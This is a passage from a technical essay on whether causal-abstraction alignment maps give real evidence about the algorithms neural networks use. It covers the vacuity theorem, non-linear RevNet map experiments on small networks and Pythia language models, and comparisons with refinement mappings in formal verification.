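With n inputs and one inner variable, there are n² pairs of source and base, and only n of them use the same input twice. If a is the network's ordinary accuracy, an unrestricted map can therefore reach an IIA of

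1 − (1 − a)/n.

For a network that is wrong on every one of 1,000 inputs, this is 99.9%. A random sample of interventions would rarely include one of the failures. The theorem does not apply to such a network, since no map is perfect for it, but someone measuring IIA on a sample could easily mistake this near-perfect map for a perfect one. This makes it less surprising that Sutter and colleagues could align an algorithm with language models that cannot do the task.

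The formula describes the best possible map for a known list of inputs. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, because constructing it requires perfect information about the hidden states and the rest of the network. The theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent can find such a map from limited data, or whether a map found this way would work on new inputs.

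### Algorithms spread over several layers

If an algorithm has inner variables in several layers, an intervention in one layer affects the activations in the next. Sutter and colleagues handle this by building φ one layer at a time, starting from the input. At each layer they make sure that three things hold after any combination of permitted interventions in earlier layers:

- The coordinate for each variable in this layer determines the value that the algorithm gives the variable after the matching interventions.
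- If the network continues from here, it gives the output that the algorithm predicts.
- The spare coordinates determine the values of all variables in earlier layers.

In a layer without variables, φ leaves the activations unchanged. In a layer with variables, the construction is the same as before, except that the list of states to label now also includes those that result from earlier interventions. The list is still countable because every permitted intervention takes its values from one of countably many earlier runs.

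The three conditions support one another. τ computes a variable from the values of its parents, which lie in earlier layers. The previous layer's coordinates determine these values, and the network passes this information to the current layer. The new φ then encodes all of it in every coordinate, including the spare ones that no intervention overwrites. So when an intervention creates a new combination of coordinates in this layer, they still determine what the algorithm would do, and we can choose activations with the right output as before.

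To pass the information on, the network's layers must keep different activation vectors distinct, including those that no input produces. An intervention in the first layer can create such vectors, like our (32, 0). If the second layer turned two of them into the same vector, it would erase the difference between two interventions, and a later variable might depend on that difference. A layer with ReLU units can easily do this, since such units turn all negative values into 0. The problem does not arise for algorithms whose inner variables are all in one layer, like the three for hierarchical equality.

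### A map that depends only on the outputs

An alignment map cannot be perfect if the network and the algorithm give different outputs on some input. So under the first four assumptions, a perfect map exists if and only if their outputs match on every input.

Similarly, with sound auxiliary variables, a refinement mapping from S1 to S2 exists exactly when S2 allows every external behaviour of S1. But a verifier doesn't know beforehand whether S2 allows them all, and finding a mapping proves it for infinitely many behaviours. An interpretability researcher can usually test the network's answers by running it, and looks for an alignment map to learn about the steps in between. If every algorithm with the right answers has such a map, finding one is no evidence about those steps.

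Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, see the theorem as a stronger version of the triviality arguments that Putnam and other philosophers raised against simple mapping theories of implementation, but they don't reject unrestricted translations as a definition of implementation. They adopt a view of causal explanation on which explaining a system means saying how it would respond to various manipulations. The theorem guarantees that for every intervention on the algorithm, there is a manipulation of the network that has exactly the predicted result, and they suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling the network. They conclude that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much.

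Geiger and colleagues also compare the theorem with results that people usually present as good news. In 1970, for example, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People use such results to infer internal structure from successful behaviour. Geiger and colleagues point out that the results put no restriction on the mapping that reveals this structure and don't show how the system represents anything.

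The control is real, but the 16 combinations show that it comes from our choice of activations. We used the algorithm to decide when the network should output True, then gave the network activations for which it outputs True. Anyone who knows which activations produce which outputs can control a network this way, using any algorithm to choose the outputs.

### A translated circuit

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for hierarchical equality that shows the mismatch between algorithm and mechanism without numbering any inputs. The circuit has two inner variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the first two items match. D₂ is computed directly from all four items and holds the final answer. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁.

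The usual algorithm compares *L* and *R*, which record whether each pair matches, but the circuit never computes *R*. We can nevertheless translate the circuit's variables as follows:

- *L* is true if D₁ is 1.
- *R* is true if D₁ and D₂ are equal.

The translation is invertible because D₁ and *R* together determine D₂. It also gives *R* the right value on every input. D₂ is 1 exactly when *L* and *R* agree, so if D₁ and D₂ are both 1, *R* must be true. The other three cases work the same way.

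Interchange interventions succeed too. On the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which translates to *L* being true and *R* false. The intervention replaces *L* with its value on the source input (0, 1, 0, 0), which is false. Both variables are then false, so the algorithm predicts True. Translating back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1, and the circuit outputs 1, as predicted.

Changing D₁ had no effect because nothing reads it. The output changed because the inverse translation wrote a new final answer into D₂. An intervention on *L* alone in the algorithm is therefore an intervention on the answer in the circuit.

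Geiger and colleagues also ask how to hold *L* fixed for all inputs. Holding it true requires setting D₁ to 1 and replacing the function that computes D₂ with one that reads only the last two items and returns 1 if they match. Holding it false requires setting D₁ to 0 and making D₂ return 1 if the last two items differ. (The paper sets D₁ to 1 here, which appears to be a slip.) Setting one variable of the algorithm therefore means installing a new computation, with its own connection to the inputs, in another part of the circuit.

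They expect many readers to feel that this circuit does not really implement the usual algorithm. They attribute this feeling to intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and they keep the broad definition of implementation.

### Maps that also read the input

Sutter and colleagues define φ separately for each layer, so it can use only that layer's activations. Geiger and colleagues allow a translation to be any invertible function on the values of all the variables in a model, including its inputs. Such a function can leave the input x unchanged and apply a different invertible map φₓ to the activations for each x. The layer then need not contain any information about the variable we are looking for.

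To see why, let h(x) be the layer's activations on input x, and let V(x) be the value of the algorithm's variable. Let y(x, v) be the algorithm's output on x when we force the variable to have the value v. We assume that V has at most countably many possible values, written as numbers. Then, for each input x:

1. For every possible value v, choose an activation vector gₓ(v) from which the network outputs y(x, v). For the variable's actual value, V(x), choose h(x) itself. Make all the choices different.
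2. Let φₓ send gₓ(v) to the latent coordinates (v, 0, …, 0), and extend it to an invertible map on the whole space.

Choosing h(x) for the actual value is correct because the network solves the task. Reachability of the outputs provides the other vectors.

Take any base b and source s. The source's map turns h(s) into (V(s), 0, …, 0), and the base's map turns h(b) into (V(b), 0, …, 0). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base's vector gives (V(s), 0, …, 0). The inverse of the base's map turns this into the vector g_b(V(s)), from which the network outputs y(b, V(s)), the algorithm's prediction. Every interchange intervention therefore succeeds.

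The argument doesn't require countably many inputs, distinct activations or a spare coordinate, because the map takes the input directly. In the earlier construction, the spare coordinate recorded which input was the base, and that record had to come from the activations.

We can check this on the case that no ordinary alignment map could fit. The base (1, 1, 0, 0) and the source (0, 0, 0, 0) both had the hidden layer (0, 0, 0, 0), and the algorithm copied the first item. The base's first item is 1, so we let φ_b send the natural state (0, 0, 0, 0) to the coordinates (1, 0, 0, 0). We also let φ_b send the activations (0, 0, 0, 1), for which the network outputs False, to the coordinates (0, 0, 0, 0). The source's first item is 0, so φ_s sends the natural state to (0, 0, 0, 0). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (0, 0, 0, 0), which the inverse of φ_b maps to the activations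 (0, 0, 0, 1). The network then outputs False, as the algorithm predicted.

The hidden layer is identical for the two inputs, so the value of the first item must have come from the maps. The same construction works for a layer that contains only the network's final answer, and for any algorithm that computes this answer.

One could object that such a map violates the purpose of the definition. In a footnote, Sutter and colleagues (2026) note that strict constructive abstraction requires the copied activations to contain enough information to predict the algorithm's variable. They assume that this holds for transformers because different inputs give different activations. In our example, the latent coordinate contains enough information but the activations do not, so if a map reads inputs, the requirement would have to apply to the activations themselves. Checking whether outputs agree after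 interventions cannot reveal a violation of this requirement.

Methods with some of this freedom already exist. HyperDAS, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a second neural network (a hypernetwork) to automate the search for where a model stores a variable. The hypernetwork takes the prompts as input, so the intervention can depend on more than the activations it replaces. Sutter and colleagues list Sun's team among the researchers concerned that methods based on causal abstraction may introduce new information instead of reflecting how the model behaves.

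The concern applies even when each intervention is linear. Suppose a method can choose one direction in activation space after seeing both prompts, and then replaces the base's component along that direction with the source's. The method can make the network give the source's answer by choosing the direction from the base's activations to the source's, which makes the patched state identical to the source's state, or keep the base's answer by choosing a direction perpendicular to that one, which changes nothing.

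On a task with two possible answers, this already covers every pair where the algorithm's prediction matches the answer to either prompt. The method would only have to determine which answer the algorithm predicts. In the remaining pairs, both prompts have the same answer and the algorithm predicts the other one, as in the first interchange we did by hand. For these pairs, the chosen direction has to lead to a third state with a different output.

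## Experiments with non-linear alignment maps

The theorem leaves open whether gradient descent can find a suitable alignment map. Sutter and colleagues tested this on small networks and on language models, using distributed alignment search with three kinds of map.

### Three kinds of map

The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable of the algorithm needs its own set of neurons. A greedy search builds these sets by repeatedly adding to each the neuron that most improves the fit, up to a fixed limit.

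The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in the original search method, so it can rotate or reflect the activation space but can't bend it.

The non-linear map φ is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, a neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. Each layer splits its input into two halves, a and b. It adds a function of b to a, then adds a function of the new a to b. These functions can be any neural networks, because inverting the layer only requires recomputing their outputs and subtracting them. For example, the map that sends (a, b) to (a + b², b) bends some straight lines into parabolas, but subtracting b² restores every point. More or wider layers let the RevNet bend the space in more complicated ways, so the experimenter can adjust how much freedom φ has.

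### Hierarchical equality

The first network has three hidden layers of 16 units and classifies whether two pairs of items match in the same way. Each item is a list of four real numbers. The trained network is right more than 99% of the time. For each algorithm, Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 others. The task has only two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%.

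With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, both for the algorithm that computes *L* and *R* and for the one that computes only *L*. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. Whether the two equalities seem to be present early in the network and gone by the third layer therefore depends on the alignment map used.

The paper's definition of the network suggests why linear maps struggle in the third layer. After that layer, the network only takes weighted sums of the activations and picks the answer with the higher score. If φ is linear, the difference between the two scores after an interchange is u + v, where u depends only on the source and v only on the base. Suppose the algorithm takes *L* from the source and *R* from the base. Then u + v must be positive in the two cases where *L* and *R* agree and negative in the two where they differ. But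 with one u for each value of *L* and one v for each value of *R*, u + v has the same total over the two agreeing cases as over the two differing cases, and that total can't be both positive and negative. At least one case in four must be wrong, so if the cases are equally common, no linear map can exceed 75% accuracy.

A RevNet can exceed that limit only by doing some of the computation itself. Nothing in the network after the third layer can compare the source's *L* with the base's *R*, so the comparison must happen in φ⁻¹, which is the first place the two sets of coordinates are combined. The near-perfect score in this layer is therefore partly due to the map.

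Sutter and colleagues also looked for the algorithm with both equalities in untrained networks, whose weights were random. In the first layer, their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs. Simpler maps reached high scores only gradually, as the network learned the task. Wider RevNets and larger blocks of coordinates for each variable also raised IIA.

The third algorithm, which copies the first item, was an exception. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem suggests that a suitable map should exist. A check of 1.28 million random inputs, repeated with ten random seeds, found no two with the same hidden state, which is evidence against the explanation that the network merges different inputs.

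The problem seems to be that the RevNet isn't flexible enough. IIA never rose above 55%, even on the 1.28 million interventions used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 interventions, IIA on that set rose to over 99%, so the RevNet could fit a short list of cases, as a lookup map does.

Distances between hidden states suggest why this algorithm is harder to fit. In the third layer, the closest states found for inputs with the same *L* and *R* were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in *L* or *R*. For the raw inputs, the corresponding distances were 0.085 and 0.16. The network brings inputs closer together when they differ only in ways irrelevant to its answer, and a map for the third algorithm has to separate them again.

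### Rival algorithms in a network trained to use one of them

We don't know for certain which algorithm an ordinary trained network uses, so a high score for an unexpected algorithm could mean that the network really uses it. Sutter and colleagues removed this doubt in an experiment reported in their appendix.

The inputs have three pairs of items. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ record whether each pair matches. The right answer is (E₁ and E₂) or (E₂ and E₃), which by the distributive law of logic is the same as E₂ and (E₁ or E₃). This gives two algorithms:

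- And-Or-And has the inner variables "E₁ and E₂" and "E₂ and E₃", and outputs True if either is true.
- And-Or has the inner variables "E₂" and "E₁ or E₃", and outputs True if both are true.

One experiment used a network trained so that interventions on chosen neurons in its second layer had the effects that And-Or-And predicts. The network was then frozen and tested for both And-Or-And and And-Or. With identity and linear maps, IIA in the second layer was essentially perfect for And-Or-And and about 75% for And-Or. With a RevNet, the two scores were almost the same. For a second network, trained to use And-Or, the simpler maps gave perfect IIA for And-Or and about 65% for And-Or-And, while the RevNet gave perfect IIA for both.

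This is stronger evidence than the results from random networks, because here the right answer was known and the simpler maps recovered it, while the more flexible map lost a real distinction.

In networks trained only to give correct answers, the choice of map affected which algorithm scored higher. With linear maps, And-Or did, especially in later layers, where the score for And-Or-And approached 50%. With one-layer RevNets, And-Or-And did. It reached nearly perfect scores even when the RevNet was only four units wide, whereas And-Or never reached a perfect score in the second layer at any width tested. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may first encode And-Or-And in a simple form and later in a non-linear one.

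### Language models that can't do the task

The experiments with language models use the indirect object identification task. The model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues compare only the first tokens of the two names, so random guessing is right about 50% of the time.

We call the two names A and B in order of first appearance. If B is the giver, as in the example, the names follow the pattern ABBA and the answer is A. If A is the giver, the pattern is ABAB and the answer is B. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the pattern is ABAB, and uses it to choose between the names. If we use the mango text as the base and copy this variable from an ABAB source, the prediction changes from Juana to Kristi. The names still come from the base, whatever names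 the source contains.

The experiments used four models from Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from different stages of training. The models have 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Sutter and colleagues intervened on the middle layer of each model and assigned half of that layer's coordinates to the variable. Only the two larger models learned the task.

With RevNets, IIA was perfect or near-perfect for randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The two small models never learn the task, but RevNets could still align them after training, with lower IIA than before training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that small models' hidden states concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the information it needs. Random weights may leave more of that information accessible.

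They followed the model with 410 million parameters through training. It begins to learn the task only around step 3,000, but the results depended heavily on the map:

| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| RevNet with 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| RevNet with 4 layers | Mostly similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNets with 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
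| Linear | Nearly perfect only in the fully trained model |

The dip may come from a stage at which the model predicts words mainly by how common they are and largely ignores the context.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but as with the network for "p and q", this assumption matters only for runs in which no coordinate changes. IIA scores only runs with interventions, and almost all of these combine two different texts, so φ⁻¹ can return activations that produce the required name.

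Suppose a random model prefers "Kristi" after the mango text, and we copy the variable from another ABBA text. The variable keeps its value, so the algorithm still predicts "Juana". The run counts as a success only if the patched model switches from "Kristi" to "Juana". The score therefore rewards an intervention for correcting the model's mistake, even though the intervention has no effect on the algorithm.

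The linear map's score followed the model's own performance much more closely than the eight-layer RevNet's did. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the model therefore represents the pattern linearly, but they say they cannot justify this formally, and they note that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. They call the underlying problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may miss information that the network encodes non-linearly, but without that restriction there is no principled way to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be.

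### When a map exists but training does not find it

A low score is also hard to interpret, because the search can fail for reasons unrelated to the network. For the random model with 31 million parameters, the map's training loss plateaued between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. Anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have reported a failure. The two smallest models also needed higher numerical precision and a higher learning rate for the search to converge.

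Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the model with 410 million parameters, trained from different random seeds. Most could be aligned perfectly. One version learned the task, but even the non-linear map failed to align with it. The researchers suspect they had not trained the map well enough, since they lacked the computing resources to tune it thoroughly.

In the main experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but names could appear in both. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, again with the largest model. For the randomly initialised model, even complex maps now failed. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

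The failure is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a map exists. If a map works like a lookup table for texts about Juana and Kristi, there is no reason to expect it to work for names it was never trained on. The trained model evidently processes different names similarly enough for a map learned on some names to work on others.

New names exposed a problem that new sentences had not. But a map can work on new inputs without revealing the network's algorithm. In hierarchical equality and the distributive-law task, the items are random lists of real numbers, so the test items were almost certainly new. The maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks, and they made And-Or and And-Or-And look almost equally good in networks trained to use one of them. The maps can't have simply memorised cases. They had learned something general, but part of it was how to perform the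 task themselves. In the language-model test, Sutter and colleagues tried only the ABAB/ABBA algorithm, so we don't know whether a rival algorithm would also have passed with new names.

Maps other than RevNets can also produce problematic alignments. In a follow-up on trained language models, published in November 2026, Sutter and colleagues found that a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates produced alignments with variables that, they argue, the models do not use.

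## The soundness conditions applied to alignment maps

A verifier who adds an auxiliary variable to a specification must show that hiding it gives back the original behaviours, but researchers who fit an alignment map to a network don't have to show anything similar. This difference may explain the vacuity theorem, and the lookup maps behind the theorem might fail the verifier's conditions. To find out, we have to decide which part of an alignment corresponds to the auxiliary variable.

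### What corresponds to what

We can write a network as a state machine. Its external variables are *input* and *answer*. Its internal variables are *layer*, which counts the layers, and *act*, which holds the current activations. Each step adds 1 to *layer* and applies the next layer's function to *act*, and the last step sets *answer*. The algorithm is also a state machine with the same external variables. Its internal variables are its inner nodes, such as *L* and *R*.

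One option is to compare the alignment map φ with a refinement mapping, which must express *L* and *R* in terms of the network's variables. Applying φ and then τ does this, since φ turns *act* into latent coordinates and τ computes *L* from *L*'s block of coordinates. On this comparison, φ is the first half of the expression and does not need to be invertible, because refinement mappings may discard information. For example, the mapping from B to A reduced a whole sequence of inputs to a count and a sum.

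The other option is to treat the latent coordinates as an auxiliary variable, *lat*. We add *lat* to the network's state machine and require it to equal φ(*act*) at the start and after every step. The rule for history variables allows this because the new value of *lat* depends only on the network's own variables. So *lat* is a history variable, although it holds no information beyond the present state.

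The two readings are compatible, since we can add *lat* and then use τ as the refinement mapping. But both leave out φ⁻¹, which an interchange intervention uses to compute *act* from the edited *lat*. A verifier only computes higher-level values from lower-level ones, never the reverse.

Published comparisons with program analysis are brief. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, has one remark on abstract interpretation, in which an analyst replaces exact values with summaries such as "positive" and computes with the summaries. The paper describes it as constructive abstraction for acyclic models in which each high-level variable corresponds to a single low-level variable, with τ as the abstraction operator and τ⁻¹ as the concretization operator. Concretization goes from high level to low level, but it turns "positive" into the set of all positive numbers, whereas φ⁻¹ returns one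 particular activation vector. The lookup construction depends on the freedom to choose that vector.

*Research agenda*, a post on formalising abstractions of computations such as neural networks, comes closer to refinement. It considers functions from the full states of a computation to abstract states, and requires that taking a real step and then abstracting give the same result as abstracting and then taking an abstract step. The post lists as a limitation that each real step needs its own abstract step, which refinement mappings avoid by allowing stuttering. It also gives two useless functions that meet the condition, one that leaves every state unchanged and one that sends every state to the same abstract state. In verification, the shared external variables rule out the second function unless those variables never change.

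### Test 1: runs without an intervention

The verifier's two conditions, AV1 and AV2, require that an added variable neither create nor remove behaviours. The variable *lat* meets both for any φ, by the history-variable rule.

Suppose we also send the activations through φ and back during a run. Invertibility then matters because it guarantees that φ⁻¹(φ(*act*)) equals *act*. This requirement excludes some maps. In the small network for "p and q", the input (1, 1) gives the activations (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is above the threshold of 1.8. A map that rounded them down to (0, 1) would lower the sum to 1, and the network would wrongly output False. But every invertible map meets the requirement, including all the lookup maps.

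Geiger and colleagues prove something stronger. They start from a causal model and an arbitrary invertible translation of its variables, which we can again call φ. If F stands for the model's mechanisms, the translated model has the mechanisms φ∘F∘φ⁻¹: it translates back, applies the old mechanisms and translates the result forward. Now fix some of the translated variables. Geiger and colleagues construct a matching operation on the original model:

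1. Apply the old mechanisms.
2. Translate the result with φ.
3. Overwrite the chosen variables.
4. Translate back with φ⁻¹.

The solutions of the two models then correspond exactly. The proof only substitutes definitions and cancels φ against φ⁻¹, so it works for any invertible φ. Translation therefore preserves even the effects of interventions, provided we count the four-step operation as the counterpart of fixing a variable. That operation may change every variable's mechanism in the original model at once.

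So the literal soundness condition can't be what alignment maps lack. They satisfy it, and the vacuity theorem holds anyway.

### Test 2: runs with an intervention

When an intervention combines coordinates from two runs, the lookup map of Sutter and colleagues sends the combination to activations chosen for the output they produce. The network never reaches these activations on its own.

An intervention that sets *act* to φ⁻¹(*lat*) looks like an auxiliary variable interfering with the system. Verifiers add ghost code to a program for a proof and later erase it, and the rules for ghost code forbid regular computations from using ghost values. If *lat* is the ghost variable, the intervention breaks this rule, but it does so under every alignment map, including rotations and the identity map. Interventions are supposed to interfere with the system, so a ban on interference would rule out the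 whole method.

We can try a narrower condition. Suppose the network's specification includes an action that overwrites *act* at the chosen layer. If the action may write any vector, every alignment map is again sound. If it may write only natural states, AV1 rules out some maps. The lookup map for "p and q" fails because it sometimes moves the network to (32, 0), which is not a natural state. The rotation that recovers p and q satisfies AV1, because replacing p always gives the state for one of the four inputs.

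Unfortunately, a map for the rival algorithm can pass too. That algorithm computes E, which is true if p and q are equal, and then outputs "E and p". Let φ send the four natural states to these coordinates:

| Input (p, q) | Activations | Coordinate for E | Other coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | (0.94, 0.34) | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (0.60, 1.28) | 1 | 1 |

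With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, copying the coordinate for E changes the base's coordinates from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which belong to the input (1, 1). The network outputs True, as the rival algorithm predicts. Every other interchange also ends in a natural state and gives the predicted answer, so IIA is 100%. In terms of the original inputs, the intervention "on E" changed q from 0 to 1 and left p unchanged.

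We can count how much the narrower condition excludes. Without it, all 4,096 patterns of outputs are possible. With it, the four natural states must form a complete grid, so that every value of the first coordinate occurs with every value of the second. There are three cases:

- In a 2-by-2 grid, the first coordinate separates the inputs by p, q or E, and the second by one of the other two. This gives six patterns.
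- If the first coordinate is the same for all inputs, interventions change nothing. This gives one pattern.
- If the first coordinate alone identifies the input, interventions always produce the source's answer. This gives one more.

Only eight of the 4,096 patterns remain, but the rival is one of them. Any two of p, q and E determine the third, so the list of natural states gives no reason to prefer p to E.

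A lookup map is only partly analogous to an unsound auxiliary variable. In verification, the dangerous additions are those that violate AV2, as the counter that stopped at 3 did, and so remove behaviours that might refute the claim. A lookup map removes none of the network's ordinary behaviour. It adds new runs whose outputs agree with the algorithm, and researchers count those runs as evidence. These runs violate AV1 only if we decided beforehand that interventions must end in natural states, and the definition of an alignment map contains no such restriction.

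### Test 3: independence from the target

The check on an auxiliary variable does not refer to the higher-level specification, so a sound variable is sound for every target. The vacuity theorem, by contrast, guarantees a map φ for each algorithm A, but no single φ works for every A. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the algorithm that copies p predicts False and the rival that computes E predicts True, so no single φ can satisfy both if they use the same coordinate for their inner variable.

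If we had to fix φ and the block of coordinates before choosing an algorithm, the sixteen outputs in the small network would also be fixed. Only algorithms that predict those outputs would pass, so the test would no longer be vacuous. Distributed alignment search instead chooses the algorithm first, then trains φ on that algorithm's answers.

A verifier also chooses auxiliary variables with the target in mind. A refinement mapping depends on the target even more directly, because it must supply values for the target's internal variables. So dependence on the target can't be a fault in itself.

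A verifier checks a mapping against the steps of the lower-level specification. Those steps are the same whatever mapping the verifier has chosen, so a bad mapping fails the check. A researcher checking an alignment map φ, however, uses outputs computed from activations that φ⁻¹ has produced, so changing φ also changes the runs meant to test it.

Testing on new interventions can expose a map that has memorised its training cases, but it does not restore independence, because the new labels come from the same algorithm and the new activations from the same φ. An unsupervised method would be closer to the verifier's procedure because it learns its features from activations, without labels from an algorithm. But a verifier can search freely, whereas trying many unsupervised methods until one fits a favoured algorithm would bring the dependence back.

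### Test 4: what each map is supposed to show

Refinement hides the higher-level specification's internal variables, so S1 can implement S2 without storing them. For example, the averaging machine A implements B without keeping the inputs that B records in *seq*.

Researchers make a stronger claim when they report that a network solves hierarchical equality by computing *L* and *R*. They mean that something in the network corresponds to *L* and that the network uses it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) draws a similar distinction within causal abstraction. Two models can agree under all matching interventions, but this agreement doesn't show where the lower-level model represents each higher-level variable. Constructive abstraction specifies the location by assigning a separate block of low-level variables to each high-level one. After an arbitrary translation, though,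 these are blocks of latent coordinates, so φ also determines the location.

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a toy case in which two variables have the same value on every input under consideration, but only one of them causes the output. A simpler model has a single variable that causes the output. The post argues that the causal theory lets this variable stand for the one that does not cause the output, which would give a false impression of what causes what. This would not be a problem in verification, because if two variables are equal in every reachable state, a refinement mapping can use either, and the proof is equally good.

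Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, give three criteria for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The history variable added in A meets the first criterion because it contains every input, but it fails the second because no step of the machine may depend on it.

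This makes it hard to apply the verifier's soundness conditions to interpretability. An auxiliary variable is acceptable because it doesn't affect the system, but a variable in an interpretation is interesting only if it does. Even a proof that *lat* is a sound history variable would not show whether the network uses anything that *lat* contains.

Geiger and colleagues apply the second criterion less strictly. They accept that the circuit with the idle variable D₁ implements the usual algorithm for hierarchical equality after translation. The representation of the first pair's sameness then can't be a set of circuit states, so they identify it through an operation that puts the circuit into the appropriate condition. On this view, the translation preserves information and use. But the operation would not show which quantities the circuit computes and then reads.

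### How completeness becomes vacuity

The completeness proof for refinement and the vacuity proof for alignment maps both work by making a complete record available and looking up the higher-level values in it.

| | Refinement | Alignment maps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | A whole behaviour of S1 | The whole input, which each coordinate identifies |
| Source of the higher-level values | A matching behaviour of S2 | A run of the algorithm on that input |
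| Why suitable values exist | S2 allows every external behaviour of S1 | The algorithm gives the network's answers |
| Extra work for interventions | None | Choosing activations with the predicted outputs |

In neither case does the lower-level system have to compute the higher-level variables. Once we have the record, we can compute them ourselves.

With sound auxiliary variables, a refinement mapping exists exactly when S1 implements S2, so its existence settles the question that the verifier asked.

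Now let *M* be the claim that a network reaches its answers by computing an algorithm's inner variables, and let *O* be the claim that their outputs agree. Let *E* be the existence of an unrestricted alignment map. Under the theorem's other assumptions, *O* guarantees *E* whether or not *M* is true. In terms of probabilities:

P(*E* | *M*, *O*) = P(*E* | not *M*, *O*) = 1

By Bayes' rule, P(*M* | *E*, *O*) = P(*M* | *O*). If we already know that the outputs agree (*O*), learning that a map exists (*E*) should not change the probability we assign to the claim about the mechanism (*M*).

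A method that is complete for behaviour, meaning that it never misses a true claim about behaviour, must accept every system with the right behaviour, however it works inside. The method is therefore vacuous as a test of mechanism, because it must also accept systems with the wrong mechanism. If a verifier took the existence of a refinement mapping as proof that A stores its past inputs, the argument would be just as bad as the corresponding argument about a network.

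The problem lies in the claim that *some* map exists. A particular φ is still informative, because it determines which activations to write and what the network will do next. Geiger and colleagues, in their general definition, ask whether a given pair of maps, one for states and one for interventions, relates two models. Rubenstein and colleagues had earlier required only that a suitable map for interventions exist, given the map for states. Geiger and colleagues regard this difference as inessential, which seems reasonable for comparing definitions. But for evidence about mechanism, it matters a great deal whether we have examined a particular map or only know that one must exist.

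### Is complexity the real problem?

One could object that it is unfair to blame alignment maps for their complexity, since verifiers don't limit the complexity of refinement mappings. A refinement mapping that takes a million lines to write down is still a valid proof, and Lamport and Merz criticised the lookup proof only for its lack of usefulness.

This objection is right about verification, and it shows that complexity alone can't make a map untrustworthy. A refinement mapping can be as complex as we like because nothing it computes goes back into the system. We could delete the computed columns for *num* and *sum* from the running-average table, and machine B would still produce the same outputs. An interchange intervention, however, needs φ⁻¹ to produce the patched run, so a complex φ⁻¹ can perform some of the algorithm's computation itself, as the non-linear maps did in the third layer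 of the hierarchical equality network.

A limit on complexity may still help by restricting how much computation φ⁻¹ can perform. But the limit needs a separate justification, because refinement theory doesn't provide one.

### Interventions as part of a specification

Someone might also object that refinement has no interventions, so we have been comparing two different kinds of relation. Implementation concerns the behaviours a system has, whereas interventions concern what would happen if we changed something mid-run.

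Work on abstraction in verification supports the distinction. A linear-time property is a condition on single executions. As *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains, if every execution of an abstraction has such a property, so does every execution of the underlying system. Branching-time properties, which concern the different ways a system could continue from a state, need separate treatment because their truth can change as the abstraction becomes finer. Implementation in the sense of Lamport and Merz is a linear-time notion. Interventions go further than branching, since they may put a system into a state it could never have reached.

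*Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* (2017) had already called for theories of causation that behave well under refinement. It proposed a correctness condition, which requires every cause in the abstract model to correspond to a cause in the more detailed one, and a completeness condition for the reverse direction. It also stated that there was no known work on abstraction or refinement for structural equation models, the kind of causal model that researchers now use to describe algorithms in networks. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations between causal models that same year.

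We can still express interventions as refinement by making them part of the external interface. We add an external variable *cmd* to both specifications, with commands such as "take *L* from source s". Given this command, the algorithm replaces the value of *L* with its value on s. The network applies φ to the base and source activations, copies the block for *L* from source to base, and applies φ⁻¹ to the result. The network then implements the algorithm exactly when every permitted interchange gives the predicted answer, i.e. when IIA over these interchanges is 100%.

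In this version, φ appears in the network's own *Next* formula. It is therefore part of the lower-level system, not a refinement mapping or an auxiliary variable, and changing φ gives us a different system. The vacuity theorem then implies that for any algorithm with the right outputs, we could in principle combine the network with a translator so that the combination implements the algorithm, including under interventions. A verifier would see this as an unsurprising fact about what one can build from a network and a sufficiently powerful translator. Nobody would infer from it that the network had been running the algorithm before we attached the translator.

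### What the matching outputs still show

The theorem matches a network only to algorithms whose outputs agree with the network's. The unrestricted test is therefore arguably no emptier than refinement, since both establish agreement about what an outsider can observe.

This is correct for a perfect map that covers every input. But a refinement mapping proves agreement over infinitely many behaviours, whereas researchers measure IIA on a sample, so fitting an alignment map does not extend their comparison of outputs to all inputs. The IIA score may not even reflect agreement on the sample, because it mostly comes from runs in which an intervention has changed the activations.

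A layer that merges inputs can fail an unrestricted test. A perfect score over all interchanges therefore shows only that the layer has kept the distinctions the algorithm needs, not that any later layer uses them.

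## Whether restricting alignment maps to linear ones is enough

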